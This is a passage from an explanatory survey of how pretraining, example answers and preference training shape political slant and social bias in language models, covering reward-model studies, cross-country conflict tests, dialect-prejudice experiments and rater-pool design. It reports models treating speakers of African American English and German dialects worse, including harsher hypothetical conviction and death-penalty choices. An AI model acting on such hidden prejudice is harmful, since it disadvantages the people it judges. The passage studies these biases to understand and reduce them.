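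Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided this problem by using only the order of the scores. They measured how often nine reward models agreed with PRISM participants about which of two chatbot answers was better. Depending on the model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for location and 1 to 6 for gender. Comparing only the highest and lowest groups exaggerates the gap for religion, because religion has more categories than gender and some of them are small. Some groups may also have chosen topics that led to harder comparisons.

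The preference data also mattered. Two of the reward models started from the same Mistral model but learned from different comparisons. Their gaps were 15 and 10 points for religion, and 8 and 5 for location.

In another test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of various groups, then had a reward model score the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Christian ones −6.94, Muslim ones −7.08 and Buddhist ones −7.23. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the 0.9 gap between non-religious and Buddhist answers corresponds to a 71% chance of the non-religious answer being preferred. But GPT-4o wrote every answer, and models often stereotype the people they imitate, so the reward model may score answers written by actual Buddhists differently. The researchers suspect that uneven recruitment of raters caused the differences, but biases inherited from pretraining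 could produce the same pattern.

They also tried training reward models to score such answers equally. For a Llama-based model, the average gap in agreement between groups fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its scores on four standard tests also fell, by 5 to 11 points. Some of the apparent gain in fairness may come from this lower accuracy, because a less accurate model agrees with every group closer to half the time, which shrinks the gaps.

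Scores can also depend on whom the prompt describes. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a Skywork reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. A fixed bonus is harmless in the training method they used, because it compares only answers to the same prompt. The bias becomes harmful if the reward model also ranks answers differently for different groups, for example by favouring a warm tone for women and a direct list for men. Standard training widened the differences in answer quality between groups, so the bias was probably more than a fixed bonus.

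### Can training on facts produce a political slant?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models without any human preference data. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets that covered science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers, and simple facts written by AI.

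They then tested the models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, also leaned left.

For each of five topics, the table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated from the study's regression results. The two kinds of model use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

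| Topic | Existing reward models | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

One possible cause is political content in the datasets. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. Another possible cause is style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for instance, a model could learn to score both lower. To check this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the slant only for the facts written by AI.

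Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the left-leaning slant follows from the goals of training. On this view, honest models side with scientific consensus, which the right disputes more often than the left on subjects such as climate change. Harmless models favour fairness and avoiding harm, while developers do not give similar weight to conservative values such as loyalty and authority.

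Harmlessness cannot explain the slant in the models trained only on facts. If honesty were the cause, the slant should be strongest where the evidence is clearest. But in these models, the gap on climate change was less than a third of the gap on labour unions, where people disagree more about values. The existing reward models fit Hagendorff's argument better, since their gap was largest on climate change.

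Pretraining could explain both the slant and its growth with model size. Ceron and colleagues found that Pythia's training text, the Pile, leans left. If careful factual writing and left-leaning positions often appear in the same sources, rewarding one could also raise the scores of the other, and larger models would learn more such associations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining may explain the differences between topics, but they do not determine the overall cause. GPT-3.5 may also have made the left-leaning test statements more convincing than the right-leaning ones.

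An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could continue pretraining one base model on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text, as Feng and colleagues did, then train both as reward models on the same facts. If each reward model leaned the same way as its pretraining text, pretraining would be the likelier cause. If both leaned left, Hagendorff's argument about honesty would gain support.

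### Why a representative rater pool is not enough

Suppose a developer recruits raters who perfectly represent the public, and they split evenly between answers A and B to the immigration question. A reward model that had learned only from them would score the two answers equally. But if the raters never compared essays on immigration, pretraining might cause the model to score A 0.2 higher, the same gap as if 55% of raters had chosen A.

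The language model may also favor A, because developers often build it and the reward model from the same model family. If it initially gave A 60% of the time, full optimization at β = 0.1 would raise that to 92%, compared with 88% from a neutral start.

The lead of 0.2 is hypothetical, and enough direct comparisons of A and B would shrink it. The choice of raters therefore matters most on the questions they judge. To find an inherited bias on other questions, a developer could ask the same raters about subjects left out of the training data and compare their choices with the reward model's scores.

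## Which stage of training shapes a model's views most?

A slant in a finished chatbot could come from its pretraining text, its example answers or its raters' choices, and different studies point to different stages. In an early comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the 1,498 poll questions in OpinionQA. They compared each model's answer probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using a similarity scale on which 1 means the two distributions are identical.

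The base models' views came closest to those of people with low incomes, moderate politics and Protestant or Catholic beliefs. The views of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback moved towards those of liberal, well-educated and high-earning people. The table shows the shift in OpenAI's davinci series.

| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Income under $30,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
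|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

Between davinci and text-davinci-003, similarity fell for every group in the table, but it fell less for liberals (0.053) than for conservatives (0.090), so the models moved towards liberals only in relative terms. The change in the groups' ranking is clear only in the two later models. AI21's post-trained model stayed closest to moderates and people on low incomes, so training on human feedback does not always make a model resemble liberals.

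The general fall occurred partly because text-davinci-003 usually gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, while people within real groups disagree. Confidence can also affect which group a model seems to resemble, as may have happened when reward models were compared with American survey respondents. But when Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with each group's most common answers, text-davinci-003's answers matched those of liberals and moderates, which suggests that more than its confidence had changed.

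OpenAI's later models resembled groups that had much in common with the InstructGPT raters, many of whom were young graduates. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that such raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

### Taking sides between countries

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) make the boldest case for post-training. They described conflicts between two countries to the base and finished versions of seven open models, and each version had to choose which country acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the other country claims that the crew made a navigation error.

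The researchers used 28 pairs of countries and swapped the order of the names. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, and based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios where the two questions usually drew opposite answers. Their scores are log-odds, so 0 means a model favours neither side. The table shows the four Chinese families' scores for questions asked in English, with the equivalent chance of siding with China in brackets.

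| Model family | Developer | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) |

The three Western families (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. If that counts as moving towards their developers' side, then six of the seven families did so, all but Yi.

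The change in Qwen hardly depended on the wording of the question. Qwen still favoured China when instructed to be as neutral as possible, though its score fell by more than half. It even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland.

The general pattern is much less certain. If each family were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move the same way, towards or away from their developers' side, one time in eight (sign test, p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each change gives p = 0.032. But two of the families are doubtful. Bladon and Bent left GLM's base model out of their description of base models because it behaved as though it had already been trained on example instructions. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence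 of its preferences. Without these two families, four of five moved towards their developer's side, and the sign test gives p = 0.38.

Counting a shift against China as siding with a Western developer is also imprecise. The French company Mistral's finished model scored −1.46 on France when asked in English, so it tended to side with France's opponents. It favoured France only when asked in French (+0.45).

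"Near-neutral" overstates the neutrality of the base models too. Apart from GLM's, their scores on China ranged from −0.73 to −0.15, and the lowest was as far from neutral as the finished Yi model's. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the other base models may have preferences that a forced choice does not reveal.

The results also depend on whether a model explains its reasoning before choosing. When the researchers let the finished models do this, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it picked China about as often as the other country. GLM, a Chinese model that had looked neutral, fell from −0.10 to −2.47 and now sided strongly against China. The researchers did not repeat this test on the base models, so it does not show how post-training changed reasoned answers.

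### Evidence for pretraining in the same experiment

All seven base models were more favourable to China, by 0.06 to 0.81, when Bladon and Bent asked in Chinese rather than English. Base models have not been through post-training, so it cannot explain this difference. The difference fits Waight and colleagues' finding that Chinese state media in the training text makes answers in Chinese more favourable to the government. The translations could also be partly responsible, because Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

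Post-training did not reliably widen this language gap. Five of the seven finished models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but on average their gap was only 0.20 larger than the base models' gap, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66).

Waight and colleagues also found direct evidence that a slant from pretraining can survive post-training. Their Llama 2 models still differed after identical English fine-tuning. In another test, the researchers gave commercial chatbots the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The chatbots completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases from memory, so post-training had not erased that material.

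### Is it the humans?

Bladon and Bent compared models before and after all of post-training, which includes example answers, AI-written data and company policy as well as raters' judgments. Their title blames "the humans", but they did not study any raters, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of post-training caused the changes or whether any developer intended them.

Governments can also influence post-training. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A company could follow such rules through its example answers or its instructions to raters, whatever the raters believe. But the rules apply to all four Chinese developers, and only Alibaba's finished model clearly favoured China, so regulation alone does not explain the results.

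AI-written data can carry opinions even when it is about something unrelated. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained pairs of "teacher" models to favour the survey answers of opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from a test of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, and smaller "student" models learned from those answers. In every combination tested, the students' survey answers differed in the same direction as their teachers'. A developer who trains a model on mathematics examples written by another company's model could therefore give it some of that model's opinions, even if no rater expressed them.

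### Example answers and preference data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the stages of post-training separately. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. As training progressed, they repeatedly tested the models with 550 questions from PRISM, covering 11 topics that included immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

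For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of AI-written tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of support (view A) by 15 points.

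These changes match the example answers. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both collections were made to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views. Because ChatGPT wrote the answers in WildChat, OpenAI's raters and policies may have indirectly influenced the new models.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two widely used sets of preference data, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's early comparisons. They conclude that this stage changed the models' stances very little, which fits some of their results better than others. Training on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method related to DPO, raised support by 27 points on climate change and 18 points on immigration. The 18-point rise is larger than the effect of Alpaca's examples on the smaller Llama model.

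They argue that the changes are small because the chosen and rejected answers usually express similar values and differ mainly in length, tone or style.

To test this, the researchers had a Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always marked as preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was. With the supporting version, DPO moved the smaller Llama model 53 points towards supporting immigration, and SimPO moved it 15 points. With the opposing version, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which did not become its main stance.

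Reinforcement learning hardly moved the model's views in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they found larger shifts when the penalty was weaker (a smaller β). Because DPO and reinforcement learning with this penalty have the same optimum in theory, the difference between their results probably depends on the settings, the reward model and the length of training. It does not show that reinforcement learning cannot change a model's views.

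### Why examples can reset a view

The order of the stages matters because imitation and preference training affect a model's existing lean differently. Liu and colleagues showed this with 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. They reworded part of the set and used it to train eleven versions of Llama 3.1, each on a different mix of the two parties' answers. On the questions covered in training, the versions' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%.

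The researchers then trained each version further. A second round of training on example answers, about half from each party, brought every version to roughly equal agreement with both parties. DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones returned to balance only when a clear majority of the choices came from the opposing party.

The formulas for the two methods predict this result. Imitation pulls a model towards the even mix in the examples, while preference training adds the raters' lean to the model's existing one. Suppose a model gives answer A to the immigration question 90% of the time. Evenly split raters would leave it there. To bring it down to 50%, the scores must satisfy:

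r_A − r_B = −β × ln 9

At β = 1, B has to win 90% of the comparisons, while at β = 0.1, 55% is enough. The majority that developers need to undo an earlier lean therefore depends on their choice of β as well as the strength of the lean.

Liu and colleagues also found that models exaggerated the majority's share of opinion in their training data. A model trained on a 70–30 mix sided with the larger group on more than 70% of the questions covered in training. Their experiment was more concentrated than ordinary post-training, with 25 rewordings of each question, but the exaggeration persisted when they mixed in general tasks. It was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Opinions on questions not covered in training shifted in the same direction, but less.

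Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of the Gemini models' safety-related traits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on example answers together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this, and they do not claim that it holds for other companies' models.

### Why do the findings conflict?

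Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers shape a model's views more than ordinary preference data does, but they deliberately left pretraining out, so their result does not show how either compares with it. Waight and colleagues showed that pretraining text can cause a slant, but did not test how much different kinds of post-training could change it. Ranking all the stages would require an experiment that varies each of them in the same model.

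Some of the conflict comes from models' willingness to answer. A lean from pretraining may become measurable only after post-training teaches a model to answer questions. Comparing the model before and after post-training would then make post-training look like the source of the lean. This explanation fits Mistral much better than Qwen, whose base model gave 99.8% of its probability to the two permitted answers and still showed almost no preference on China.

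Studies also differ in whether they measure the direction of a view or its strength. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already leans the same way as the finished model, but more weakly. Pretraining could set the direction of a view and post-training could strengthen it. A weak lean might also help explain why Santurkar and colleagues found base models closest to moderates, although the OpenAI and AI21 models they tested are several years older than Olmo 3 and learned from different text.

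The topic also matters. Web text contains many arguments about welfare and immigration, and Ceron and colleagues found very similar positions on such policies across different pretraining collections. Web text probably contains far less about whether China or Indonesia was right in an invented border incident. When pretraining leaves a model leaning only slightly or not at all, even a modest influence from post-training can decide which side it takes. This would explain both the strong link between training text and views on domestic policy and Qwen's large change on foreign conflicts, but nobody has tested both topics at every stage of one model's training.

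A stage can also explain what models have in common without explaining how they differ. Suppose two developers start with base models that give answer A 64% of the time. One developer's post-training adds 0.5 to the log-odds of A, and the other's subtracts 0.5. The finished models give A 75% and 52% of the time. Both still lean towards A because of pretraining, but they differ only because of post-training. Bladon and Bent looked for differences between developers, while Ceron and colleagues mainly found a lean that most of their models shared.

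Pretraining can matter more when base models differ. Christian and colleagues traced differences between reward models to the Llama and Gemma models underneath them, and training on identical preference data did not quickly remove those differences. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are departures from logical decision-making. The study fine-tuned different base models on the same sets of instructions to see whether the biases followed the base model or the instructions. It concluded that the biases mostly come from pretraining and that fine-tuning only modifies them.

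Preference training may also change stereotyping less than it changes stated opinions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed Olmo 2 1B, a small open model, on a test that compares stereotyped sentences with alternatives, where 0.5 means no overall preference. The model scored 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning rewarded answers a program could check, so stereotyping had little effect on the reward. Liu and colleagues likewise found that scores on three social bias tests did not consistently follow changes in the models' political and religious opinions.

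## Does preference training remove bias, add it or hide it?

Researchers have found that preference training can reduce bias, increase it or hide it, sometimes in the same model. A model with a hidden bias answers direct questions about a group fairly but still treats its members worse when the cues to their membership are less obvious.

### Being fair when told to be

The early evidence that preference training removes bias comes from models now several generations old. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3, the model it was built from, when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic. Preference training had mainly made the model better at following instructions.

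InstructGPT showed no improvement on stereotyping tests, which compare the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences. It scored as more biased when told to be respectful. But the score was the entropy of the two probabilities, with lower entropy counted as more bias. Entropy is highest (1 bit) when both sentences are equally likely, and falls to 0.47 bits when either sentence has a 90% probability. A model that strongly favored the less stereotypical sentence would therefore look as biased as one that strongly favored the more stereotypical one.

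Ganguli, Askell and colleagues had more success with Anthropic's models in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). One of their tests describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer fits a negative stereotype, the largest model scored about 0.20. Asking the model to avoid stereotypes cut the score by about 43%, or by about 84% when it was also asked to reason first. More preference training lowered the score with or without these requests. The models still answered accurately when the text did say who was struggling, so they had not just become reluctant to answer.

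In another test, preference training removed a bias and then produced the opposite one. The researchers asked models whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and changed only the student's race. Early in preference training, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students, even when told to ignore race. The gap closed after about 600 training steps, and by 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to admit them. The raters' comparisons were the same throughout, so the amount of training alone determined which group was more likely to be admitted.

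Ganguli and colleagues saw this ability only in models with at least 22 billion parameters, but Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, found it in smaller ones too. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) found that such instructions help most when the model already ranks the right answer first. It suggests that the instructions change the output more than the model's internal processing.

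Newer models reject stereotypes when asked about them directly. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B agreed with statements linking Black people to weapons, guilt or negative traits. The base model gave a biased response 49.6% of the time and the post-trained model 8.1%. Some of that drop may come from learning to answer such questions at all, since a model responding at random could also score near 50%.

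### Who gains most from post-training?

Post-training can also add a bias by helping some people more than others. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. In one task, the models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English. The Mistral base model guessed about 8% of the words correctly, whatever the dialect. The table shows how much supervised fine-tuning raised that figure in two models built on the base model.

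| Model | American (points) | Nigerian (points) | Indian (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Training on example answers improved results for every group, but across the models the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training changed the results much less, and in one model it significantly improved only those for American English. Most of this inequality therefore came from the example answers rather than from ratings.

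The effect on other languages depended on which languages the examples included. Tülu 2 was meant to be an English assistant, but 13.1% of its examples were in other languages, and its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, and its accuracy at finding answers in a text fell significantly in six of those nine languages. Tülu 2's accuracy on that task also fell in Bengali, which made up only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples.

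Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 2's base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Every model they tested made the same switch. The models also moved towards American opinion relative to Jordanian and Chinese opinion, but not relative to German or Australian opinion. Santurkar and colleagues had found a similar shift between groups within the United States.

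These shifts do not show that raters passed on their opinions. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's judgements instead of people's. The fourth is Llama 2 Chat, and Meta did not release the version between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the effects of the two stages cannot be separated.

One result suggests that a biased reward model need not produce an equally biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling reward model score 181 countries as answers. It placed the United States second, behind Morocco. Its ranking of the countries in a 2023 Gallup poll closely matched Americans' own (a rank correlation of 0.85). Yet the language model trained with this reward model kept a ranking close to its base model's. Ryan and colleagues think that the training prompts rarely raised such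 questions, so the reward model's preferences among countries had little chance to affect training.

### Praise in the open, prejudice by dialect

The best-known evidence of hidden bias concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two accents. They put 2,019 tweets in the dialect, and a standard American English translation of each, into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". They compared the probabilities that twelve models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. In a second version, the tweets in the two dialects had different meanings, as they would in real life.

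When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 linked them most strongly to the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of the dialect, the strongest links were to "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The models' hypothetical decisions differed too. Given only a tweet presented as the defendant's words, they chose to convict speakers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1%. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. Real courts would have more evidence, so these rates show only that dialect can affect a model's decision when it has no other information.

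The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback had changed. The table shows how favourable the models' top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An open mention of African Americans | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| A text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Training made the open stereotypes much more favourable but left the hidden, dialect-based ones almost unchanged, so the gap between them widened. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because GPT-3.5 had also learned from example answers.

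In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) applied three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B, and one of them to Mistral 7B, mainly using Anthropic's early comparisons. With DPO alone, Llama 3's probability for the average trait rose by about 19% after African American English relative to standard English. But it rose by nearly the same amount for every trait, so the model still linked much the same traits to each dialect. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the average change was only about 5%. Translating the preference data into African American English did not change the overall pattern.

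Their base model, Llama 3, linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to standard English. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so fuller training might have had a larger effect.

### Why raters would miss it

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers remove open racism because they know to look for it, while few people notice prejudice against a dialect. The format of preference data probably adds to the problem. A rater sees two answers to one prompt, which is enough to spot an insult but not to spot unequal treatment, because that requires comparing answers to different prompts. If someone asks for career advice in African American English and both answers suggest low-paid work, the rater can only choose the better of the two, without seeing that the same question in standard English would have drawn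 more ambitious suggestions.

Sun and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which safety training takes effect only when the model processes a prompt as being about race. They had models pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The base version of Llama 3 70B paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time and the post-trained version 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. They examined the activations of a smaller Llama 3 model and found that the post-trained version tended to process "black" and "white" as colours, while the base version was about equally likely to process them as colours or races. When they inserted activations from a prompt clearly about race, biased pairings in the smaller model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

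The 91.4% figure is weaker evidence of growing racial prejudice than it appears. English often uses "black" for bad things and "white" for good ones, so a model that treats the words as colours could produce the same pairings without racial bias. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time. In two smaller Llama models, *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that bias on indirect tests stayed roughly stable as preference training continued, while openly stated bias fell. The studies agree that such training does little to reduce indirect bias, but differ on whether it increases it.

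### Do newer models still judge people by dialect?

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three models rated the standard English versions higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, and larger when they were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52%.

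Some of this may reflect a judgement of style. The largest differences were on traits such as articulation and sophistication, and the smallest was on determination. The originals are casual tweets, and the paid workers who translated them may have made their versions more formal.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids that problem by using Wikipedia articles. It pairs 350 texts in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations. All ten models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, linked dialect writers to negative traits. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave them jobs that need less education. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but the models linked them to unfriendliness.

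The bias in this study was open. The models showed more bias when told that a person writes in a German dialect than when shown the dialect text. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that labelling the dialect usually increased the bias when the models compared tweets side by side. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the earlier study named a racial group, not a dialect. The results are compatible if post-training suppresses open prejudice mainly about the groups that developers and raters watch for, which include racial groups but probably not Bavarian speakers.

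Dialect also affects ordinary writing tasks. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on tweets in African American English. All six favoured standard English continuations even when the text so far was in the dialect, so a writing assistant built on one of them could gradually replace the user's voice. The models also labelled each tweet and a standard English version of it as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. An AI translator wrote the standard versions, so slight changes in meaning could explain some of these differences.

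Attempts to reduce dialect bias have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, which reduced the gap on some traits and widened it on others. The July 2026 study of African American English had more success by adding a fixed adjustment to the models' internal activations as they ran. This shifted the models towards matching the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative.

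The newest model tested in these dialect studies is GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, so the studies don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 have the same prejudice.

### What do people see in ordinary use?

Most of these experiments send fixed prompts straight to a model. OpenAI's hidden instructions, web search and memory of earlier conversations also affect the answers people get from ChatGPT. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit of the product itself. The centre recruited 160 Americans in five states just before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent ChatGPT political questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then scored the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to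 +3 (favouring Republicans).

ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But with memory on, its answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the judges' scale. That is about the same as moving one answer in twelve by one step. The difference seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised rather than in their tone or sources. These results are preliminary and the effect is small, but an audit that reported only average slant would miss it in an evenly divided group of users, because the shifts towards Democrats and Republicans would cancel out.

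Companies' own figures also need careful reading. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all answers, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political answers could show bias. Anthropic's even-handedness test avoids this problem because it uses only political prompts, but they are not a sample of what users ask.

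In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies' tests can overlook subtle differences in wording and reasoning. They wrote legal scenarios in which one country wrongs another, then swapped the countries' names and asked seven open models to classify, assess or defend the action. An AI judge scored how unevenly each model treated the two versions, from 0 to 15. Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than control pairs of invented or uncontested countries, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. Some of the gap arose because a model refused the task, or disputed the facts, for only one of the two countries. The control pairs are needed because rewording the opening sentence alone also produced a good deal of inconsistency.

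### Why tests and ordinary use disagree

A test that allows only two answers can make a chatbot look much more partisan than it does in use. Suppose a chatbot answers the immigration question by setting out both positions 80% of the time, arguing for A 12% of the time and arguing for B 8% of the time. If a test permits only A or B and the model keeps the same ratio of A to B, it picks A 60% of the time, or every time at temperature 0.

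A questionnaire can also miss bias. A chatbot that always declines to choose would look neutral, even if its longer answers gave one side the better arguments. Forced-choice questions help detect a weak lean, and open-ended answers show whether users encounter it.

Neither kind of test can show where a slant came from. Suppose an outside audit finds that a chatbot argues for A in 70% of its one-sided answers. Raters who favoured A could have moved a neutral starting model that far, or evenly split raters could have left an existing slant in place. A hidden instruction from the developer could produce the same result. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need the starting model, the raters' comparisons and the training settings. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish these for their current models.

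This limits what neutrality rules can achieve. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. Those documents could reveal a deliberate instruction to take sides, but not an unintended slant from the model's training text or raters.

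## How can rater pools be made fairer, and whose judgements should count?

A "fairer" rater pool could be one that resembles the public, knows the subject, or applies the company's rules consistently. These aims conflict, so developers have to decide what the raters are for before changing who rates. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

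### What are raters for?

In the first role, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. This question has no correct answer, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. The best pool consists of people who predict the designers' choices well, and the company can overrule them freely.

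Raters can also supply evidence. A pool judging whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine needs people who know about medicines, and it doesn't have to resemble the public. But whether repeating an offensive word from a pop song breaks community standards depends on what the community thinks, so a representative sample is usually the best evidence.

If raters have authority, the company must follow their decisions even when it disagrees. Coyne argues, for example, that the public should decide whether a chatbot may refuse to say who won the 2020 US election, even though that question has a factual answer. Raters gain this authority by being a random or representative sample of the public, and probably only if the company agrees to accept their decisions.

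The raters' role also determines how developers should handle disagreement. Removing raters who disagree with the others makes sense when there is a right answer or a company policy to match, but it defeats the purpose when the raters are there to represent the public.

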